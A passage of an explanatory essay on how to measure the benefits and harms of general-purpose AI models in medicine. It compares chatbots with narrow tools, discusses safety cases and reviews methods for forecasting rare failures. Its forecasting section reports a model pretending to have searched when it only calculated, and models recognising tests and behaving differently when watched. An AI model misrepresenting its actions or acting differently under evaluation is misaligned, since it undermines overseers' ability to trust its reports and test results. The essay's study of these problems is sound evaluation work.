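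Alarifi and colleagues suggest that such a sensitive model might still help as a second check or to sort urgent cases. That seems optimistic, because the model would mark 93 cases in 100 as urgent. They may also have used a model earlier than GPT-5.2 for some of the cases, since their evaluations began in September 2025 and the dated version of GPT-5.2 that other researchers used is from that December.

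Figures from such a group can't be applied to screening. The radiologists' own specificity was 56.4% here and 98.5% in MASAI, but the Saudi radiologists were not necessarily worse. Every patient without cancer in their group had something suspicious enough for a doctor to order a biopsy, whereas most women who attend screening have nothing suspicious to find.

The other study, *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), compared four general-purpose models with three radiologists on mammograms from 179 women. The models were GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark. When asked to estimate the chance of cancer, the models were right for 65 to 72% of breasts and the radiologists for 64 to 83%, so the least accurate radiologist did slightly worse than every model.

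Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "probably cancer" and "probably not", so a reader who ranks the cases well can still score lower if the cut-off is badly placed. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. Even the weakest radiologist had an AUC of 0.81, well above the best model's 0.73.

The researchers then gave the models the same images with the suspicious area outlined by hand. The best two, Claude Sonnet and Muse Spark, now did about as well as the radiologists, who had no outlines. This is encouraging for a tool that helps a doctor judge a lump she has already found. But much of the work in screening is finding the suspicious area, and here people had already done that for the models.

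The outlines also led Gemini to recommend many more biopsies. Without them, it recommended a biopsy for 72% of the breasts that needed one and correctly advised against one for 65% of the others. With them, it recommended a biopsy for 214 of the 215 breasts. Perhaps it treated the outline itself as evidence that something was wrong. Its accuracy was still 61%, because the two radiologists who set the reference answers had judged that 61% of the breasts needed a biopsy.

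Ardakani and colleagues ran each model only once per case. The images were compressed, which may have lowered the scores, and came from a public collection that the models might have been trained on, which may have raised the scores.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model with no special training on mammograms, reached an AUC of 0.68 for cancer on images from unfamiliar sources. Models adapted to mammography from images alone averaged 0.59, and mammography models trained on both images and text averaged 0.67. These results are evidence against the idea that a narrow model must always be better at a narrow task. However, they provide little evidence about chatbots, because DINOv3 is not generative. It analyses images and produces no text.

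### GPT-6 and Claude Fable on skin cancer

By late 2026, newer models had replaced all of these chatbots. The closest comparison for the newer models is in dermatology. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports an October test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lynch, a dermatologist, randomly chose 200 skin lesions from a public collection in which biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. Each model saw two photographs of each lesion, one taken through a skin microscope, and picked one of six diagnoses.

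The narrow model was Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. Lynch trained it further on 68,011 skin images, which took about twenty minutes. The training data excluded the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients. Inception v3 correctly diagnosed 125 of the 200 lesions, or 62%. GPT-6 Astra correctly diagnosed 84 and Claude Fable 85, or 42% each. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 56% to 69% for Inception v3 and 35% to 49% for the two chatbots, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

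The network had an advantage because its training images came from an archive run by the same international collaboration that released the test images. Real patients also have a medical history, which none of the three systems received. The results are much less clear for melanoma, the most dangerous of the six conditions. The network recognised 13 of the 30 melanomas, Claude Fable 11 and GPT-6 Astra 8, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

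The kinds of mistake matter too. The old network misclassified 17 melanomas, 14 of them as harmless moles or warty growths. GPT-6 Astra misclassified 22, but it labeled 14 of those as basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. A doctor following GPT-6 Astra's diagnosis would at least have treated those 14 lesions, whereas the network's errors might have led a doctor to send the patient home. However, GPT-6 Astra also overdiagnosed basal cell carcinoma. It labeled 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were.

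### Radiology's Last Exam

Mammograms and skin photographs each test one narrow skill. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases from all over the body, each with a single clear diagnosis visible in the image. In August 2025, the team gave the test to five leading models, four qualified radiologists and four trainees.

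The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 came first among the models with 30%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came last with 1%. The researchers had deliberately picked cases that separate experts from beginners, so GPT-5's score does not mean it would misread 70% of ordinary scans.

Three months later the same laboratory ran the test on Google's newest model. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that it scored 51% through the ordinary web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more computing effort. The title is a little premature, because with only 50 cases the confidence interval around 51% runs from about 37% to 65%, and the trainees' 45% is well within it. But the improvement on GPT-5's 30% was large for three months.

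A second version, with 200 cases and 16 models, had appeared by July 2026. Models give a confidence level with each answer and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

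Under these rules a less accurate model can come out ahead. Suppose one model is always fully confident and gets 120 cases right and 80 wrong. It scores

(120 − 80) × 10 = 400.

Another gets only 100 right and 20 wrong, and admits that it doesn't know the other 80. It scores

(100 − 20) × 10 = 800.

The scoring suits medicine, where a doctor can deal with "I don't know" by asking a colleague but may act on a confident mistake.

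Radiologists scored 988.7 points, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly as many correct answers as the radiologists, so the models' remaining weakness was largely in recognising when they were likely to be wrong. The Decoder also reports that models built specifically for medicine did badly. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

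Claude models went from last of five to first of sixteen on this exam in less than a year, so anyone who cites a score from it should give the model and the date.

### Advice to the public

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health describe their symptoms in words. No narrow system does the chatbot's job, so there is no track record from a specialised system to compare with. Researchers have to measure separately whether the model gives good answers and whether people make better decisions with its help.

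Generative models do very well on written medical questions, but multiple-choice scores can overstate their ability. Florea and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered 95.2% of practice questions for the American medical licensing exams. They also describe an experiment by Suhana Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct option in a set of exam questions with "None of the other answers". A doctor who had worked out the right answer would have noticed that it was missing, but the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 85% to 49%.

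Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the difference between a model's answers and its users' decisions. In a randomised experiment published in Nature Medicine in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

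When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Much of the knowledge was lost in conversation. Users left out important details, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

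The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or less. Even so, the experiment shows that a chatbot's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how well people do when they use it.

A more recent product makes mistakes even when the patient describes the symptoms clearly. In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives said about the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the answers about emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the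 doctors who had set the standard.

The researchers chose the cases and included many near the border between urgent and less urgent, so the 52% does not measure how often real users are harmed. It also does not account for what those users would have done without ChatGPT Health, since some would have gone to hospital anyway and others would have stayed at home without asking anyone.

### Help for clinicians

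Results are better, though mixed, when doctors use the model. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in JAMA Network Open in which 50 American doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

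Access to a model that was better at the task barely helped the doctors. They may not have known how to question it, or may have trusted their own first idea too much. In a later trial by many of the same researchers, 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and took longer over each case.

Both trials used written cases, but a study in Kenya followed real patients. Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to build a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows an alert if something looks wrong. They compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment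 errors.

This is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose model can improve ordinary medical care. The tool used GPT-4o, one of the three models that failed to help the public in the Oxford experiment, but in Nairobi trained clinicians wrote the notes it worked from and decided what to do with its alerts. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. Fewer errors in the records also do not guarantee healthier patients. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better, but most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a much larger study might be needed to detect a benefit.

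General-purpose models also do well against products designed for doctors. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians. Graders marked the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that all three general models scored higher than both medical tools.

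The Decoder mentions two further studies in which the medical systems MIRA and AMIE performed about as well as general practitioners in simulated consultations. It also mentions an April 2026 study that found 21 leading models unready for unsupervised clinical use. These findings are compatible, because a system can match doctors on average in a simulation and still fail too often, or too confidently, to work alone.

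### General-purpose models at the wheel

There is much less direct evidence about driving. No general-purpose chatbot has a crash rate to compare with Waymo's, because nobody lets one drive alone on public roads. Researchers instead show the models pictures of traffic and ask them to describe the scene and say what the car should do next.

In 2025 Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues put more than 20,000 such questions to 12 models that can interpret images, including GPT-4o. They also asked the questions with the pictures blurred, darkened or removed. The models often gave plausible answers even without a picture, relying on general knowledge and on hints in the wording of the question.

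An ordinary accuracy score can hide this. Cars mostly keep going straight, so a model that always recommends going straight will usually be right, but it will be wrong when a child runs into the road. The finding fits Waymo's decision to use a language model only for hints about a scene, while other software controls the car. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of the picture. But a good score on questions about photographs still wouldn't show that a model has the speed and precision that driving requires.

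### Does one score predict another?

The argument from narrow AI assumes that success at one task helps predict success at another. Tests of general-purpose models can check a much less demanding version of that assumption, because the same model has now done several similar tasks. If a model's results on one kind of X-ray don't predict its results on another, results from a different company's software are unlikely to predict them either.

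*Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) tested five models on the same 3,646 bone X-rays, about half of which showed a tumour or similar lesion. GPT-5.2 found 69% of the lesions and correctly identified 92% of the normal X-rays as normal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 99% of the lesions but identified only 4% of the normal X-rays correctly, so it reported a lesion in about 1,760 of the 1,829 normal X-rays. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 97% of the lesions and identified 20% of the normal X-rays correctly.

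None of these profiles would be acceptable in a clinic, and they fail for opposite reasons. GPT-5.2 labelled only 66 of the 228 malignant tumours as malignant, while Claude labelled 194. A hospital that tested one of these models and assumed the others would perform similarly would have been badly misled, even though all three are general-purpose models and received the same instructions.

GPT-5.2's results also varied from one test to the next.

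| GPT-5.2's task | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer on mammograms of patients referred for biopsy (Alarifi and colleagues) | 95% | 10% |
| Need for a biopsy, from mammograms (Ardakani and colleagues) | 69% | 63% |
| The same, with the suspicious area outlined | 91% | 39% |
| Lesions on bone X-rays | 69% | 92% |

On the Saudi mammograms it flagged almost everyone, and on bone X-rays it missed nearly a third of the lesions. The patients, prompts and definitions differed between the studies, which explains part of the variation. But the second and third rows concern the same women and the same question, and adding an outline alone changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

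General-purpose models that read scans without special training often raise false alarms, though the bone study is an exception. In *Can GPT-5.0 Interpret Thyroid Ultrasound Images?*, GPT-5 cleared only 49% of harmless thyroid lumps, compared with 85% for a radiologist, and it also caught fewer of the cancers.

The success of mammogram software would have been a bad guide to what general-purpose models do well. GPT-5 answered 95% of the licensing questions correctly but judged only 58% of the film mammograms correctly. Someone reasoning from the software's success might have expected GPT-5 to read mammograms well and struggle with the broader knowledge a doctor needs. Someone who generalised from GPT-5's mammogram readings would have been too pessimistic, and would not have expected an older OpenAI model to reduce errors in Nairobi's clinics.

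## What can be carried over, and what must be measured afresh?

The 29% rise in cancer detection in the Swedish trial MASAI applies only to the version of the program it tested. But the trial's method, deciding at random which women's images the software would score, could work just as well for testing a chatbot. Methods are easier to reuse than results because they depend less on what is being tested. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the outset whether the treatment is a pill, a mammogram reader or medical advice.

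After a plane landed itself in near-zero visibility, a doctor on board wondered how soon medicine would hand its trickiest diagnoses to machines. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) argues that the landing is a poor guide to medicine, because a runway is fixed and the physics are predictable, whereas a doctor and a patient may not even agree on what they are aiming for. He still wants medicine to design for failure and keep people accountable, as aviation did to become safe.

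### A trial of a medical chatbot

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a chatbot helps women who find a lump in their breast. It could offer the chatbot to a random half of the women who contact it and give the rest the usual leaflet and phone number. With the women's consent, researchers would check medical records to see how long each took to see a doctor. If 20% normally wait more than a month and the chatbot cut that to 15%, a trial with about 900 women in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one lump in ten were cancerous, the trial would have to be ten times as large to measure delay only among women who turn out to have cancer.

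Some women in the control group would ask another chatbot anyway, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. MASAI didn't have this problem, because women couldn't use the software to score their own mammograms. The trial would still fill a gap between two earlier studies. The Oxford experiment randomised members of the public but gave them written scenarios, and the Nairobi study followed real patients but gave the chatbot's technology to clinicians.

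Outside a trial, researchers would need a human benchmark as carefully matched as Waymo's, because people take different problems to a chatbot, a nurse's phone line and an emergency department. If the sickest people go straight to hospital, the chatbot's users will do better than hospital patients even if its advice is bad.

A chatbot company should easily be able to publish its exposure, meaning how often people use the chatbot. To be useful, the count would have to separate medical questions from requests for recipes, and one version of the model from the next.

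Independent re-analysis, like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's review of crash reports, is harder because medical conversations are private and a company can't just publish them. It could let outside doctors read conversations, with names removed, from users who had agreed to this. The doctors would have to choose the sample at random, because the company could otherwise select conversations that gave the result it wanted.

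### Building trust in stages

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, wants hospitals to introduce AI gradually, the way he thinks the car industry introduced driverless cars. In an interview for KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he says the industry began with cruise control and automatic braking, then drove millions of miles with a person ready to take over before removing the driver. He thinks hospitals are right to begin with software that writes up consultations or summarises records, where mistakes are seldom disastrous. He fears that if AI kills a patient before people have learned to trust it, the backlash could set medicine back five years.

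Starting with note-taking is a sensible way to limit harm, but success at it is weak evidence that AI can diagnose. Waymo's cars drove with a safety driver and then without one, so the supervised miles tested the same skill the cars later needed on their own. Moving from notes to diagnosis changes the task. A hospital that trusted AI to diagnose because it took good notes would repeat the argument from narrow AI on a small scale. The early stage does give the hospital practice in logging errors, training staff and switching software off.

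To follow Waymo more closely, a clinic would keep the task the same and loosen supervision. For women with breast lumps, a nurse might at first read the chatbot's advice without passing it on, then approve each answer before the patient saw it, and later let answers go out and check them within a day. The clinic would let the chatbot answer questions about chest pain only after these steps.

Wachter's plan also needs someone to control access. Hospitals have committees that can do this, but patients already ask chatbots about their symptoms at home, and he calls this unregulated use probably the scariest part of the change. Evidence of safety also doesn't always increase trust. Slotkin writes that strong safety data have not led people to trust driverless cars more.

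Chu (2026), in *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries*, drew a more detailed set of lessons from Waymo for a National Academies workshop on AI in cancer care. Chu used to work at Waymo and is now chief product officer at the genetics company 23andMe. The lessons are his own, not a finding of the Academies.

Chu's most useful lesson is about misleading measures. Some states used to judge driverless cars by how many miles they covered before the test driver took over. Nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, so the figure can change even when the software hasn't. Waymo instead counts injury crashes per million miles. Chu sees the same problem with judging cancer software by how often doctors override it. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it relied on how many users rated an answer as helpful, since a woman may well give a good rating to an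 answer that falsely reassured her.

Chu's proposed replacement for override rates, using the software's own uncertainty scores to pick cases for review, is less convincing. It may sort cases well, but it doesn't measure harm, and many of the models tested on Radiology's Last Exam gave wrong answers with high confidence. The closest medical counterpart to an injury crash is a patient whose cancer the clinic missed, which is what MASAI counted.

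Chu also recommends starting where conditions are easy, as Waymo did in Phoenix, which has steady weather and a grid of roads. Cancer clinics could begin with common types of screening and send unusual cases to doctors. This is harder with a chatbot, which may not be able to tell that a case is unusual until the user mentions the crucial detail. Chu's advice to use simulation has a similar limit. Engineers understand skids well enough to simulate them, but a simulated patient would have to leave out the same details that real patients forget to mention.

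He also warns that people stop paying attention once a system rarely makes mistakes, so human oversight can be weakest when the system looks safest. Waymo responded by no longer relying on a person to watch each car. Doctors can't withdraw so easily, because they may still be liable. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls that Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law, asked whether it is fair to make a doctor the safeguard against software that has been right the last 20 times and then goes wrong.

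### Do safety cases carry over?

Chu also recommends a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at Windscale, and other industries followed, often after their own disasters. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their plans for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

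Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI have kept the name but dropped much of the practice. As they set out the reasoning, dangerous industries use safety cases, and their techniques can help with frontier AI, so frontier AI should have safety cases too. If AI developers don't adopt the techniques, that conclusion loses its support, and the method becomes a false precedent, just as a result can.

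In aviation, the safety argument begins at the design stage and continues until the aircraft leaves service. An engine's safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing dangerous. They also question which harms count. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it leaves out the psychological harm that a flattering chatbot can do to one person.

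The frontier researchers have a reasonable defence. Clymer and colleagues chose to study the decision to release a model, and noted that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues, in another founding paper, discussed the need to update a safety case over a system's life and admitted that there was "still little clarity" about what safety cases for frontier AI would look like.

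Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known ways of failing. Developers discover much of what a generative model can do only after training it, so a safety case for a chatbot has to rely more on testing than one for an engine does.

But this doesn't fully answer the criticism. Developers can't specify everything a model will do, but they choose its training data, the behaviour they reward and who may use it, and a safety case can justify those choices. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, the developer would record why it couldn't remove all knowledge about chemical and biological weapons from the training data, what safeguards it added, and who accepted the remaining risk.

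Ibrahim Habli, one of these critics, also leads a group at the University of York that has proposed a single safety argument for narrow and general systems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, sets out this argument in layers. The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The middle layer covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who work with it. The bottom layer covers the AI model, with one version for narrow models and another for general-purpose ones. A developer that has built a narrow product on a general model can link the two versions.

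For a medical chatbot, the bottom layer might contain evidence that the model refuses to give out dangerous information. The BIG argument is appealing mainly because its middle layer would still need evidence that women with lumps understand the chatbot's advice and act on it.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the approach with a narrow system that recommends drug doses for sepsis patients. The original software proposed a sudden large change in dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers traced this hazard to the training process, changed the software's inputs and added a penalty for sudden changes, which cut the figure to 8%. The penalty was easy to write because a dose is a number, but there is no such formula for misleading reassurance. The part of the BIG argument that covers general-purpose AI is also its least developed. It mostly adapts the framework by Clymer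 and colleagues, and the York researchers accept that work on such arguments is at an early stage.

There is little evidence that safety cases themselves work. Habli and colleagues report critics' objection that nobody has robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation, and concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become mere paperwork. The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and challenge it, whereas mathematics explains why random assignment works.

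### What would play the part of a crash rate?

Any safety case for a medical chatbot would need a rate of harm like Waymo's injury crashes per million miles. Conversations are the easiest unit of exposure to count, but a company could halve its rate of harm per conversation by adding enough harmless chats about cooking to double the total. Counting users suits harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence, but it treats someone who asks one question like someone who asks a hundred.

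For medical advice, the best unit to count is probably a task, such as one person deciding what to do about one new symptom. Tasks are harder to count than conversations, because the company has to recognise when several conversations are about the same symptom.

Researchers should use harms recorded by someone other than the company, such as emergency admissions, late diagnoses and deaths. They could also count these harms regardless of fault, as in Waymo's figures, by comparing all the late diagnoses among people who asked a chatbot about a symptom with those among similar people who didn't. They wouldn't need to decide whether the chatbot caused any particular late diagnosis.

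How much a chatbot appears to help depends heavily on what similar people without it did instead. Wachter thinks patients get more useful answers from a chatbot than from an ordinary web search. A web search may be the right comparison for someone who can't get an appointment, but it is much too lenient for someone who would otherwise have phoned a doctor.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard. They write mainly about military and other critical systems, and argue that generative models should meet the risk limits that already apply to other dangerous technologies. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so they think a similar error rate doesn't make it acceptable. They also object that AI companies are setting their own limits, which they think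 democratic institutions should set.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered nuclear risk analysis. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. They also write the target as 10⁻⁸, which would be 0.01 per million, so one figure must be an error. For a chatbot with a billion users, the upper limit would allow 100,000 deaths a year and the 0.1 target would allow 100.

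About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly 118 per million people. Human driving therefore exceeds Starr's upper limit of 100 per million, and so would a driverless car that merely matched human drivers. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's distrust of human benchmarks. But the fixed limit would also rule out a car that killed 110 per million, although people would be safer with it than with human drivers. A government could use both standards for chatbots, asking whether people are better off with the chatbot than without it and also setting a limit that the company must work towards even if people are better off.

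### What "rare" means with a billion users

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot seriously harms someone in fewer than one conversation in a million. If it checks a random sample of *n* conversations and finds no serious harm, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and RAND's mileage figure for driverless cars comes from the same calculation.

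If a company samples 3,000 conversations and finds none harmful, it has shown only that the rate of harmful conversations is probably below 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, it would need 3 million conversations without a single harmful one. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would take 100,000 hours to read them all, or about 50 working years. If one conversation were harmful, the company would need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. It would have to start the count again for a new version of the model.

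Software could do most of the reading, but because the harm is so rare, even a very accurate program would flag mostly harmless conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million conversations that contained perhaps three real cases.

A one-in-a-million harm sounds negligible partly because we are used to the pace at which people work. A doctor who saw 5,000 patients a year would need 200 years to see a million. But if a billion people each had one medical conversation a week with the same chatbot, a one-in-a-million harm would happen about 1,000 times a week, or 52,000 times a year, though the chatbot might still help far more people than it harmed. A test of 100,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of finding no harmful cases.

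### Forecasting failures that testers never see

Because testers can't read enough conversations before a release, AI companies have begun to estimate indirectly how often rare failures happen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with users' past ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Software grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers check their predictions against real use.

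For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes, as good medical trials do. Across three models, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The team expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

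A language model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that mammogram readers don't have. Replaying real conversations also deals with this problem. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations. Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but their predictions would be less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

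Replays are much less useful for very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk from questions rarer than any they tested. Because a chatbot's answers vary, they estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each test question instead of recording whether a single answer was safe. They then measure how quickly this chance rises among the worst questions and extend the trend to rarer ones.

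Let *p* be the chance that the worst question in *n* gets a harmful answer. The researchers found that −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻³. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

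| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

These figures are invented. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten worst test questions. In a trial on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a company can still use the forecast to anticipate a failure before anyone has seen it happen.

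The method assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the questions people will actually ask. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on WildChat messages marked as toxic, and it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. Leaving a kind of question out of the test is like building a driverless car's safety record in a city where it never snows. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining models so that their worst failures follow a predictable trend. This worked well in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, a much simpler task than giving medical advice.

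*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a different shortcut, which is to make an unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers, and calculate how likely the normal model would be to give them. For a given question, 500 samples are enough to estimate a chance of harmful answers of about 1 in 10,000. Under the rule of three, ruling out a chance that high by ordinary sampling would take 30,000 harmless answers.

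### What companies publish and what the law requires

All these methods estimate what a model will write, but measuring a harm rate also requires knowing what happens to the people who read it. Companies publish much less about that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts those shares into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

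| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figures for psychosis and suicidal thoughts are rates of distress among users. ChatGPT may have helped some of these people, harmed others and made no difference to the rest. To estimate a harm rate from these figures, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without ChatGPT.

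The estimates also depend heavily on how accurately the software detects distress. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a program that wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and calls the figures its best current estimates.

The company also estimates that an update to GPT-5 made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common in such conversations. But it does not say how common they were in real use, so outsiders cannot tell whether hundreds or hundreds of thousands remain each week. Experts who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

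*GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety report for a later model, gives error rates for conversations the company chose for their difficulty, and warns that these rates do not represent average use. Like crash tests for cars, such tests are good for comparing models but don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

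California's law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries that result when someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a chatbot wrongly reassured 1,000 women with cancer every week, the company would probably have nothing to report, because each case would be a separate, ordinary mistake.

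Neither law requires developers to publish how much people use their models. If the number of reports doubled in a year, the public couldn't tell whether the models had become more dangerous or people had used them twice as much. Waymo filled the same gap in American crash reporting by voluntarily publishing its mileage, and a chatbot company could publish how many conversations its models have.
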